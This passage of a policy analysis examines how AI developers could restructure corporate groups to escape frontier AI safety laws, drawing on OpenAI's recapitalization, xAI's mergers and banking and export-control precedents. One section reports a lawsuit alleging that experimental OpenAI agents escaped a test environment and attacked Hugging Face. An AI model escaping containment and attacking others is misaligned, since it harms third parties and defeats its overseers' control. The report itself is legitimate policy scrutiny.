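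The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk depend on whether a company places a model on the market in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo argues that commercial activity can include a company's own business, and points out that the EU's deforestation regulation defines the phrase this way. The Commission's guidelines partly support this reading. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes, but only processes that are essential for serving others or that affect people's rights.

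A model that checks every answer of a public chatbot before customers see it would probably meet that condition. The case is less clear for a model that writes code for its successor. The developer could say that its customers buy a different product, while a regulator could answer that this product would not exist without the internal model.

The Act's recitals exempt some purely internal processes but add that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the exemption never applies to the largest models, but a narrower reading leaves open which obligations are relevant to a model that nobody has supplied to a customer. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so a regulator could not rely on this sentence alone.

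The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo reads the first exemption literally, to mean that research must be the only purpose. A company that lets its accountants use the research model might therefore lose the exemption.

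A developer that plans to release a model in Europe has duties before the release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts once it is known that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be well before release. Pistillo adds that a provider's duty to assess risks covers the whole life of a model, including its development. A developer that uses a model internally for six months before launching it in Europe therefore has duties during those months. A developer that never intends to launch the model there has a much better argument that it has no such duties.

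### Leaving a market

Blocking Californian customers would not take a developer outside SB 53. The company would still have trained a frontier model, and the law's definition of deployment does not require the third party to be in California. A developer with its offices and engineers in San Francisco would have to publish a release report even if it sold the model only in Texas. Whether New York's Act applies depends more on where people use the model. A company that develops its model elsewhere and keeps the model from operating in New York could avoid that law.

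Withdrawing a model from the EU after launch is a less effective way to escape EU rules than never offering it there, because the developer has already placed it on the market and customers may still hold copies. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, so a developer could retire an older model before then instead of documenting it.

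Companies also have milder options than leaving. PPC Land reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and a provider that does not follow the code must show by other adequate means that it complies.

### The cost of moving

A common objection to worries about avoidance is that moving costs more than complying, which is often true for a company that wants to leave a regulated territory. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would gain nothing under the AI Act unless it also gave up its European customers. A developer that left the United States and no longer had an American headquarters or parent would lose the exemption for chips in the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Its American data centres would also stay behind, and one in Louisiana costs $27 billion to develop.

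Complying with SB 53 is also fairly cheap. The legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the bill. A company that already does most of what the law requires has little reason to move, and could harm its reputation with customers if it appeared to be avoiding the rest. Before the bill passed, its opponents also obtained a lower maximum penalty and confidentiality for internal risk assessments. Getting these changes probably cost them far less than relocating would have.

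These costs come mostly from moving to another place. A group that moves an activity between its own companies can keep the same customers, brand, engineers and buildings. Mannesmann's steelworkers kept working at the same furnaces after the lease, and Meta kept managing a construction project after transferring it to a joint venture.

Companies will also go abroad when a law withholds something they need. The Chinese developers rented chips in other countries because they could not legally buy the best ones. A duty to publish a safety report gives a developer much less reason to go abroad. A law that let the government block a release, as the MONITOR Act would, could give it a much stronger reason than a reporting duty does.

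## Restructurings AI companies have carried out

The public record contains no finding that OpenAI or xAI restructured to escape an AI safety law. Most of the changes came too early for SB 53 to be the reason. Newsom signed it in September 2025, after xAI had given up its public-benefit status in May 2024 and merged with the social media platform X in March 2025, and after OpenAI had announced its restructuring plans in December 2024. The EU's AI Act was already law by late 2024, but none of these changes would have taken a model outside its scope.

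OpenAI, however, proposed to remove another kind of oversight. A nonprofit controlled the company, and state attorneys general supervised the nonprofit under charity law. The attorneys general used their supervisory authority to bargain over the plan for a year.

### OpenAI's structure from 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it founded a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

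*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company's plans, says that the nonprofit also controlled the subsidiary's management and had the right to govern any AGI it developed. In an earlier letter to the attorneys general, the coalition pointed out that the duty to put the mission above everything else came from a contract, the subsidiary's operating agreement. As at Mannesmann in 1952, a private agreement provided for something that no statute required.

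But under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI's nonprofit means everyone.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI (2024) said its new structure should best serve the mission's long-term success, make the nonprofit sustainable, and equip both the nonprofit and for-profit arms to do their part. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

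Critics and regulators agreed that the nonprofit would then have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the original proposal would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, citing talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Negotiations over the details lasted until 27 October, when OpenAI and California signed a memorandum of understanding. Both states then let the restructuring go ahead.

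The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the PBC's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
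| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

### The attorneys general's terms

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. Under the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, through a special class of shares. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

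The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power. It reviews how OpenAI "and its controlled affiliates" develop and deploy models, and it can stop a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. SB 53 gives no public authority a comparable power.

The words "controlled affiliates" work like an attribution rule, so the committee could still halt a model's release if OpenAI Group moved the model to a wholly owned subsidiary. A joint venture in which the Group held 30 per cent would raise the same question about control as under SB 53. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, so it could not sell its main models to an outside buyer on its own authority. An exclusive licence might have much the same effect as a sale, but the memorandum's clause on asset sales does not mention licences.

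At Mannesmann, employees had equal representation with shareholders on the supervisory boards of the steel subsidiaries, while the parent made the major decisions. OpenAI's safety committee is part of the parent and has authority over the companies below it, so reorganising those companies is less likely to weaken its oversight.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of the following:

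- a change of control of the Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- a reduction in the rights of the Foundation's special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The last item matters because a charity regulator has less influence over an organisation that has left the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions the California Attorney General secured. The clause requires three weeks' notice but does not give the state a veto. That is still long enough to ask a court to intervene, and the state can hire experts to examine the transaction at the Foundation's expense.

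The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. But its main protection depends on the Foundation, which keeps control only while it holds the special shares. The Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Critics object most to the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap is meant to keep the mission and commercial success aligned and to avoid "fragmented governance".

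The agreement required a second Foundation-only director within a year. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. By then the Foundation's board had grown to eleven, so nine directors still served on both boards.

These nine people sit on both boards, so they have to supervise themselves. As Foundation directors, they might need to delay a model they had hoped to sell as Group directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The rule that directors consider only the mission in safety matters partly addresses this objection, since it binds them on both boards. But the rule is hard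 to enforce because a director can usually find a mission-related reason to release a product.

Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. If each share has one vote, the other shareholders could reach two thirds without the Foundation, but they would need Microsoft's votes and about 84 per cent of those held by employees and other investors. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

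The coalition also worried about the Foundation's financial incentives. The Foundation will receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which could make its directors less willing to slow the business down. The shares it already holds create a similar incentive. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) repeats a New York Times report on the Foundation's wealth, most of which is presumably shares in the company it oversees.

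Despite these objections, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It was less definite about how the outcome compared with the 2019 structure. The nonprofit had lost general control of the business, but the attorneys general had gained specific terms to enforce and regular meetings with the company.

### OpenAI's reasons

In the May 2025 announcement, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to offer its services widely. He argued that capped profits had made sense when one AI developer seemed likely to dominate, but OpenAI now had many strong competitors and wanted ordinary shares instead.

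OpenAI needed money, but that explains why it ended the profit cap better than why it planned to remove the nonprofit from control. The final structure gave investors ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in charge, so OpenAI could achieve its main financial aim without the original plan. IG Metall made a similar argument in 1980, that its proposed operating contract would deliver most of Mannesmann's savings without ending parity.

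This does not prove that OpenAI's board wanted to escape oversight. Investors may have preferred a company without a nonprofit above it, and the board may have expected to raise money more easily that way. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the talks with the attorneys general had led to several changes and that OpenAI was better for them. The first plan would still have weakened oversight considerably, and the regulators stopped it without having to prove why OpenAI had proposed it.

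The attorneys general could object to the plan before it took effect because it affected a charity's control and assets. An ordinary company that reorganised its AI business would not need their consent. SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval for a transfer to an affiliate or to announce one.

### California's suit against parent and subsidiary

A year after the agreement, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News reported the suit that November in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

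According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

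The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no threshold for training compute and apply regardless of which company trained a model. General laws like these can therefore reach a parent company that a frontier AI law leaves out, if the state can show that the parent did something wrong. But they usually apply after harm has occurred, while SB 53 requires a developer to publish its precautions beforehand.

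The safety committee's best-known power is to halt a model's release, which would not have prevented the attack because the models were still experimental. The committee can also review safety practices during development, but it needs time, staff and prompt information to do so. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that the committee would need enough resources to be effective.

### xAI drops its public-benefit status

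Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a legal form similar to OpenAI's PBC. The Decoder explained at the time that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report.

xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC investigation. Musk was then suing OpenAI, partly over its departure from its nonprofit origins. xAI did not announce the change, and few people seem to have noticed it. A year later, Altman still cited xAI in his letter as an AI lab with a public-benefit structure.

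xAI gave no reason for the change, so there is little evidence of its motive. Its directors no longer had to consider the public benefit, and the company no longer owed a yearly report. These duties were general and had not required xAI to test its models for dangerous abilities. But unlike OpenAI, xAI had no charity controlling it, and no attorney general negotiated over the change.

### The mergers with X and SpaceX

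In 2025 xAI acquired X, which already offered xAI's chatbot Grok to its users. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. The combined company planned to go public and to put data centres in space. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes the data centres as the plan behind the purchase.

SpaceX kept xAI as a separate, wholly owned subsidiary. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), based on people familiar with the deal, gives three advantages of this form:

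- *Debt.* xAI did not have to repay billions of dollars to bondholders at the time of the merger.
- *Tax.* xAI's shareholders could defer tax on their new SpaceX shares until they sold them.
- *Liability.* xAI's debts and legal liabilities stayed in xAI, which helped to protect SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits over X.

The report does not mention AI safety law as a motive, and lawyers told Reuters that large companies often use this kind of merger. But the third advantage also affects safety duties. European authorities were already investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children. Whatever its purpose, a structure that shields the parent from such claims will also shield it from a penalty under SB 53.

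SpaceX's purchase of xAI probably changed little about xAI's duties in California. If Musk controlled both companies beforehand, they were already affiliates, and SpaceX's revenue already counted towards xAI's total. Buying xAI's shares did not make SpaceX itself subject to those duties.

SpaceX could instead have absorbed xAI and run it as a department. It would then have trained any later frontier models itself and owed the duties directly. Mannesmann's parent company came under the 1951 Act in a similar way in 1959, when it absorbed its steel subsidiaries.

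SpaceX has not treated its subsidiary xAI as exempt from AI regulation. In the filing for its share sale, it named the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the filing also warned that the company could lose access to some markets because of the investigations into abusive images. Legal separation protects a parent company from some claims against its subsidiary, but the parent still bears the loss if the subsidiary falls in value.

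The share sale brought some new disclosure, because a listed company has to tell investors about serious risks. This only partly replaces the report that xAI stopped owing in 2024, since securities law protects investors and covers dangers to the public mainly when they could cost investors money. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX had left out Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures.

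The listing may also reduce what New York learns about xAI's owners, because publicly traded groups have to name fewer of them in the state's disclosure statement.

The name of the company behind Grok has since changed. Under the company's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in October, consumers contract with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin. If this is the old xAI under a new name, its duties are the same as before. If a new company took over the business, the duties for earlier models stayed with the old one. Outsiders can't tell who must report an incident with an older version of Grok unless they know which of these happened.

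New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok will test the separation between parent and subsidiary. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state has sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the company ignored warnings from its staff. To hold SpaceX liable as the parent company, New Mexico will probably have to show that SpaceX took part in the wrongdoing itself, or persuade the court to disregard the separation between the companies.

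### Microsoft and Inflection

The closest example of a deal whose form put it at the edge of a regulator's powers comes from competition law. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi. It also licensed Inflection's models and, according to press reports, paid about $650 million in total. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under new management with a different business.

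Merger law has traditionally applied when one company acquires another, or at least its shares or assets. Microsoft argued that hiring people was not a merger, but the British Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the team, together with the licence and know-how, amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired. The authority concluded that it could therefore review the deal, then cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition.

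Germany's Federal Cartel Office also regarded the deal as a merger, but found that it had no power to review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany to meet the law's ordinary threshold. Both authorities judged whether the deal was a merger by what Microsoft had obtained, regardless of the deal's form or whether Microsoft had chosen that form to avoid a review.

SB 53 has no similar provision for treating a licence and a mass hiring as the transfer of a business. If a large company made such a deal with a start-up that had trained a frontier model, the start-up would keep the duties, as the seller of a finished model does, even though the people who understood the model's dangers had left.

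## Rules that count the whole group or follow the activity

An attribution rule can stop a group from moving AI work out of a safety law's reach by linking the company doing the work to whoever owns or directs it. Lawmakers can also write an activity-based rule, which puts the duty on whoever does the work, regardless of ownership. The two approaches leave different gaps, which are clearest when a developer has a large minority stake in the company that trains its models.

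### A developer with 40 per cent of the shares

In a hypothetical case, a developer with annual revenue of $3 billion founds a separate company to train its next model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer keeps 40 per cent of the shares, names three of the seven directors and has a contract that lets it decide which models the company trains. A pension fund holds 35 per cent and names no directors. The staff hold the remaining 25 per cent. A cloud company owns no shares but rents the training company all the chips it uses.

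Based on its own revenue of $60 million a year, the training company would have only the lighter duties under California's SB 53. Whether the developer's $3 billion also counts depends on how the law links the two companies.

| Test | Developer | Pension fund | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the shares | Not linked | Not linked | Not linked |
| At least a quarter of the shares | Linked | Linked, although it directs nothing | Not linked |
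| Control in fact | Linked, if the state can prove its influence | Not linked | Linked only if dependence alone counts as control |

A majority test is easy to apply, because the share register usually shows who holds a majority. But a developer that knows the threshold can stay below it, and a 40 per cent stake with the right contract gives it most of the control a majority would. The test can also lead to the wrong owner. If the pension fund held 55 per cent, the law would link the training company to a fund that leaves every decision about models to the developer.

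At a threshold of 25 per cent, the developer would have to sell more than a third of its stake to escape the rule. It might still do so, since its contract would let it choose the models even with a 24 per cent stake. The rule also has to add related holdings together, or three sister companies could each own 20 per cent and stay below the threshold.

A threshold low enough to include the pension fund is easier to defend for counting revenue than for imposing duties. If the law only counts the fund's revenue, the training company may have to publish a safety framework, which costs the fund little. But if the law gives every linked owner the developer's duties, the fund must report on the risks of a model it has never seen, and will probably invest elsewhere next time.

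A test of control in fact is based on contracts, board seats and dependence. It would link the developer to the training company whether the developer's stake was 40 per cent or 10, and would not link the passive fund. Dependence is the hardest to judge, because any sole supplier could put pressure on the training company. A sensible test would count dependence only if the supplier used it to influence which models the company trained or released.

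The drawback is that someone has to investigate who has control, and until then the companies cannot be sure whether the rule applies to them. A law could reduce this uncertainty by presuming that a stake of 25 per cent or more gives control, unless the owner disproves it. The pension fund could show that it names no directors and has no say over training, while the developer could not. Below 25 per cent, the state would have to prove control.

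### Holding companies with one bank

American banking law reached a similar mixture after 14 years. Mahon explains in *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* that holding companies grew because the law restricted branch banking, especially across state lines. A holding company could own a separate bank in each state, and each bank would comply with the branching rules. The company could also own factories or shops, and critics feared that its banks would lend depositors' money to those businesses.

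Congress passed the Act in May 1956, three months before the Lex Mannesmann, and it too was aimed at one company. That company was Transamerica, which controlled banks in five western states and also owned insurers, a fish packer and taxi firms. The Act covered any company that held at least 25 per cent of the voting shares of each of two or more banks, or that controlled the election of most of their directors. These companies had to register with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and ask its permission to expand. They also had to give up their non-banking businesses.

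A company with only one bank had none of these duties. Congress knowingly left this gap. According to Mahon, so many of these companies owned other businesses that covering them would have made the Act nearly impossible to pass.

In 1956 there were about 117 one-bank holding companies, typically combining a small local bank with a local business. By 1965 there were 550, with deposits of about $15 billion. By the end of 1969 there were more than 890, with about $181 billion, or 43 per cent of all deposits in insured commercial banks. Deposits rose much faster than the number of companies because big banks had started using the structure. By the end of 1968, 34 large banks, including the six largest, had set up one-bank holding companies or announced plans to do so.

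The expected reform caused part of the rush. The Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, found that the number of one-bank holding companies more than doubled between May 1968 and December 1970. Many banks evidently hoped that Congress would exempt companies that already existed.

The 1970 amendments extended the Bank Holding Company Act to companies that controlled only one bank. They also let the Federal Reserve designate a company as a bank holding company if it had a controlling influence over a bank's management or policies, even if it held less than 25 per cent of the bank's voting shares. Existing one-bank holding companies could keep their other businesses for ten years, but only those they had lawfully been running on 30 June 1968. This excluded holding companies that banks formed in 1969 to benefit from the one-bank exemption.

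Owners kept forming one-bank holding companies after the Act covered them, because the structure still had financial and organisational advantages. Cyrnak, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counted nearly 7,000 applications to set them up from 1970 through 1985, and the Federal Reserve approved about 98 per cent. The approval rate could also mean that the supervisors were lenient, or that weak applicants didn't apply. Either way, the structure's survival under supervision should reassure AI developers that use joint ventures for ordinary business reasons.

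Congress had meanwhile opened another gap by changing what counted as a bank. From 1966 an institution was a bank only if customers could withdraw their deposits on demand, and from 1970 only if it also made commercial loans. An institution that did only one of these was called a "nonbank bank", and the Act did not cover a company that owned one. Until Congress closed this gap in 1987, owners who could no longer avoid the Act by owning just one bank could avoid it by owning a bank that had given up either demand deposits or commercial loans.

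### The 50 per cent rule for exports

BIS, the American export-control bureau, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. A restricted company could often get around this through a subsidiary that was not itself listed. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes the Affiliates Rule as an attempt to close that loophole.

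BIS issued the rule on 29 September 2025, with immediate effect. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists* (2025), it extended the restrictions on firms on the Entity List and a similar list of military users to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) counts both direct and indirect holdings, and adds together the holdings of different restricted firms. If one restricted firm owns 30 per cent of a chip buyer and another owns 20 per cent, the buyer is restricted too. If a restricted firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is also restricted, even though the restricted firm is entitled to only a quarter of B's profits. But the rule does not cover a company whose only restricted owner holds 40 per cent, however much influence that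 owner has.

The rule also dealt with hidden ownership. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a customer has a restricted owner but cannot find out how much that owner holds. An AI law could similarly presume that a developer is part of a large group if it will not document who owns it.

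The rule had been in force for only six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the bureau has returned to its older standard, which treats affiliates as legally distinct, so the restrictions generally apply only to the companies on the lists.

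Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule worked, and nothing in the extension notice suggests that BIS considered it a failure. The suspension does show how easily a government can drop an attribution rule that an agency made on its own. BIS could suspend this one with a notice, whereas undoing the 1970 banking amendments would have required an Act of Congress.

The bureau's newer rule on renting chips to Chinese developers uses a different test. Morrison Foerster notes that it depends on where the customer's "ultimate parent company" has its headquarters. That works well for a wholly owned subsidiary, but it is less clear whether an owner with 40 per cent counts as a parent.

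### Duties on whoever does the work

Under an activity-based law, the size of the developer's stake would not matter. The company that trains the model would have to test it, whoever stores the weights would have to protect them, and whoever runs the model would have to watch for incidents and report them. If the developer later bought the finished model and offered it to the public, it would take on the duties of an operator.

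This closes a gap in SB 53, which may impose no duties on a company that buys a finished model and runs it. It also removes the reason to sell shares to get below an ownership threshold. But, like the 1951 Act, it can miss the company that makes the decisions. In the example, the developer chooses the models and may press for an early release, but only the training company has to test them.

Companies may also divide or change an activity to escape rules based on it. Nonbank banks escaped the American law because its definition of a bank required two activities and they carried out only one. If a law defined an AI developer as a company that both trains and sells a model, a group could escape it by training in one company and selling through another. Separate duties for training, storing and running a model avoid that problem, though a group could still divide a training run into parts that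 each fall below a threshold.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It divides the ways a company might reduce its burden under the EU's AI Act into trying to stay outside the Act, trying to qualify for an exemption and trying to avoid a stricter category. A company can attempt each by changing its organisation or its technology. Attribution rules help against organisational changes, such as creating a new subsidiary, but not against technological ones.

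One such change is to use less computing power for training and more for running the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small version of Alibaba's open model Qwen matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, using a method that gave it more computing power while it worked on an answer. A law that counts only training operations would miss this gain, but a duty on the operator could cover it.

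Goemans and colleagues would therefore give some responsibility to companies that build much more capable systems on top of other companies' models, such as a coding agent that far outperforms the model inside it. These companies are best placed to test what they have built. But there are many of them, and most build harmless products, so regulators would struggle to find the risky ones. The companies may also know little about how the original developer trained the model, so the law would need to make the developer share this information with them.

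### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that safety laws should cover large AI developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. One reason it gives is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming in 2024, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

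The count is also open to dispute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes the operations a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or those it loses when a training run fails and has to restart. A developer could answer each question in its own favour and keep a model just below the threshold.

Some dangers come from the organisation rather than any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might have one highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators supervise largely as institutions because their products change quickly. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve medicines one at a time.

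Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a developer might have to regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. It could not escape this duty by distilling a large model into a smaller one, calling a new model an update or keeping a model in-house.

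But it might escape by dividing its budget. Suppose the training company in the example spends $900 million raised from its shareholders, and the developer spends $600 million on its own research. Together they spend $1.5 billion, but neither reaches $1 billion. Attributing 40 per cent of the training company's spending to the developer would bring the developer's total to only $960 million. The sample clause has no rule for combining the two companies' spending.

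Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection. They point to ways in which American law already deals with artificial divisions between companies:

- *Veil piercing.* A court holds the owners of a company liable for its debts, usually because they have abused its separate status.
- *Substantive consolidation.* A bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies.
- *The integrated enterprise test.* In labour law, closely connected companies can count as one employer.
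- *Common control tests.* Banking regulators treat companies under the same control as connected.

They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American companies develop AI at the frontier.

This answer is only partly convincing. A training company with its own staff, directors and outside investors does not look like an abuse of company law, so veil piercing would probably not help. A common control test fits the case better, but banking regulators can apply one because Congress wrote it into the statute and then strengthened it in 1970, and an AI law would need such a clause from the start. Evasion can also be lawful even when it is obvious, as Mannesmann's lease was.

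A lower threshold also makes it harder to split the spending among companies. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, that would cover companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on one model. To keep $1.5 billion of spending below the first threshold, the developer would need at least 16 companies. But the bill would also cover smaller firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a high threshold partly to protect start-ups.

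In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They were concerned that smaller developers' advanced models could be just as dangerous. The point is fair, although large technology companies have an obvious interest in seeing their smaller rivals regulated too. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those companies.

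The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to have a federal testing centre write a definition based on abilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could cover a dangerous model no matter who owned it. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious drawback, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. This objection is weaker if an outside body does the testing.

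*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Newsom convened, lists the number of commercial users as one possible threshold. If the law counted all users of a model, rather than each company's users separately, a group could not lower the number by selling the model through several affiliates. But a user threshold would miss a model that the developer keeps for itself.

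Goemans and colleagues call regulation of organisations a foundation that needs other rules on top of it. It works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, because no single company is responsible for how people use them. Requiring developers to hold licences may also favour established companies, and internal safety procedures can turn into box-ticking. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, but their criticisms also apply to its smaller competitors.

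The two approaches overlap, since spending money on AI research is an activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a mixed law as a sensible intermediate step. Under such a law, a developer that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would have duties covering how it runs its whole business. In the example, the law would cover the training company whatever its budget, but it would still need an attribution rule to cover the developer.

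### Joint responsibility and one answerable company

A law that links the developer and the training company must also settle which of them has the duties. SB 53 uses the link to count revenue and leaves the duties with the company that trained the model. Under joint responsibility, both companies would have the duties. Either could publish the safety framework, and if neither did, the state could pursue either one.

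This would fill several gaps in SB 53. The developer would have to report an incident its own security team discovered, and the state could collect a penalty from the developer if the training company had too little money. A developer that ordered a release before the tests were finished could not shift the blame to the training company.

One risk is that each company assumes the other has filed the report. Another is that a minority owner might be punished for something it could not prevent, since the training company's directors must consider all the shareholders. The developer in the example could protect itself by writing the safety duties into the contract through which it already chooses the models. The pension fund has no such contract, so joint responsibility should depend on control rather than on a 25 per cent stake. Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase "related entities acting in concert"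 fits the developer and the training company much better than it does the fund.

A law could also require the linked companies to name one company that answers to the state for the group. That company would keep the safety framework, answer the regulator's questions and report incidents from anywhere in the group. The regulator would then not have to work out which of several similarly named companies had trained a particular model.

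Companies could abuse this rule by naming one with no money and no influence. To prevent that, the law could require the named company to have authority over releases and a right to information from the others, and keep the others liable if it failed. In the example, the developer would be the better choice, because it decides which models to train and has the larger revenue. If the companies named nobody, the duty could fall on whichever of them controlled the others. They would also have to tell the state before naming a different company, so that it was always clear which company had to report an incident.

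## Rules that keep duties in force or look at purpose

An attribution rule determines which companies in a group a law covers at a given moment, but a company can still escape the law later by selling a business or moving a model. Continuation rules and purpose tests can address such changes, and so can a successor rule, which passes the duties to whoever takes over the model. All three work better if the state learns of the change early.

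### A developer that drops below the threshold

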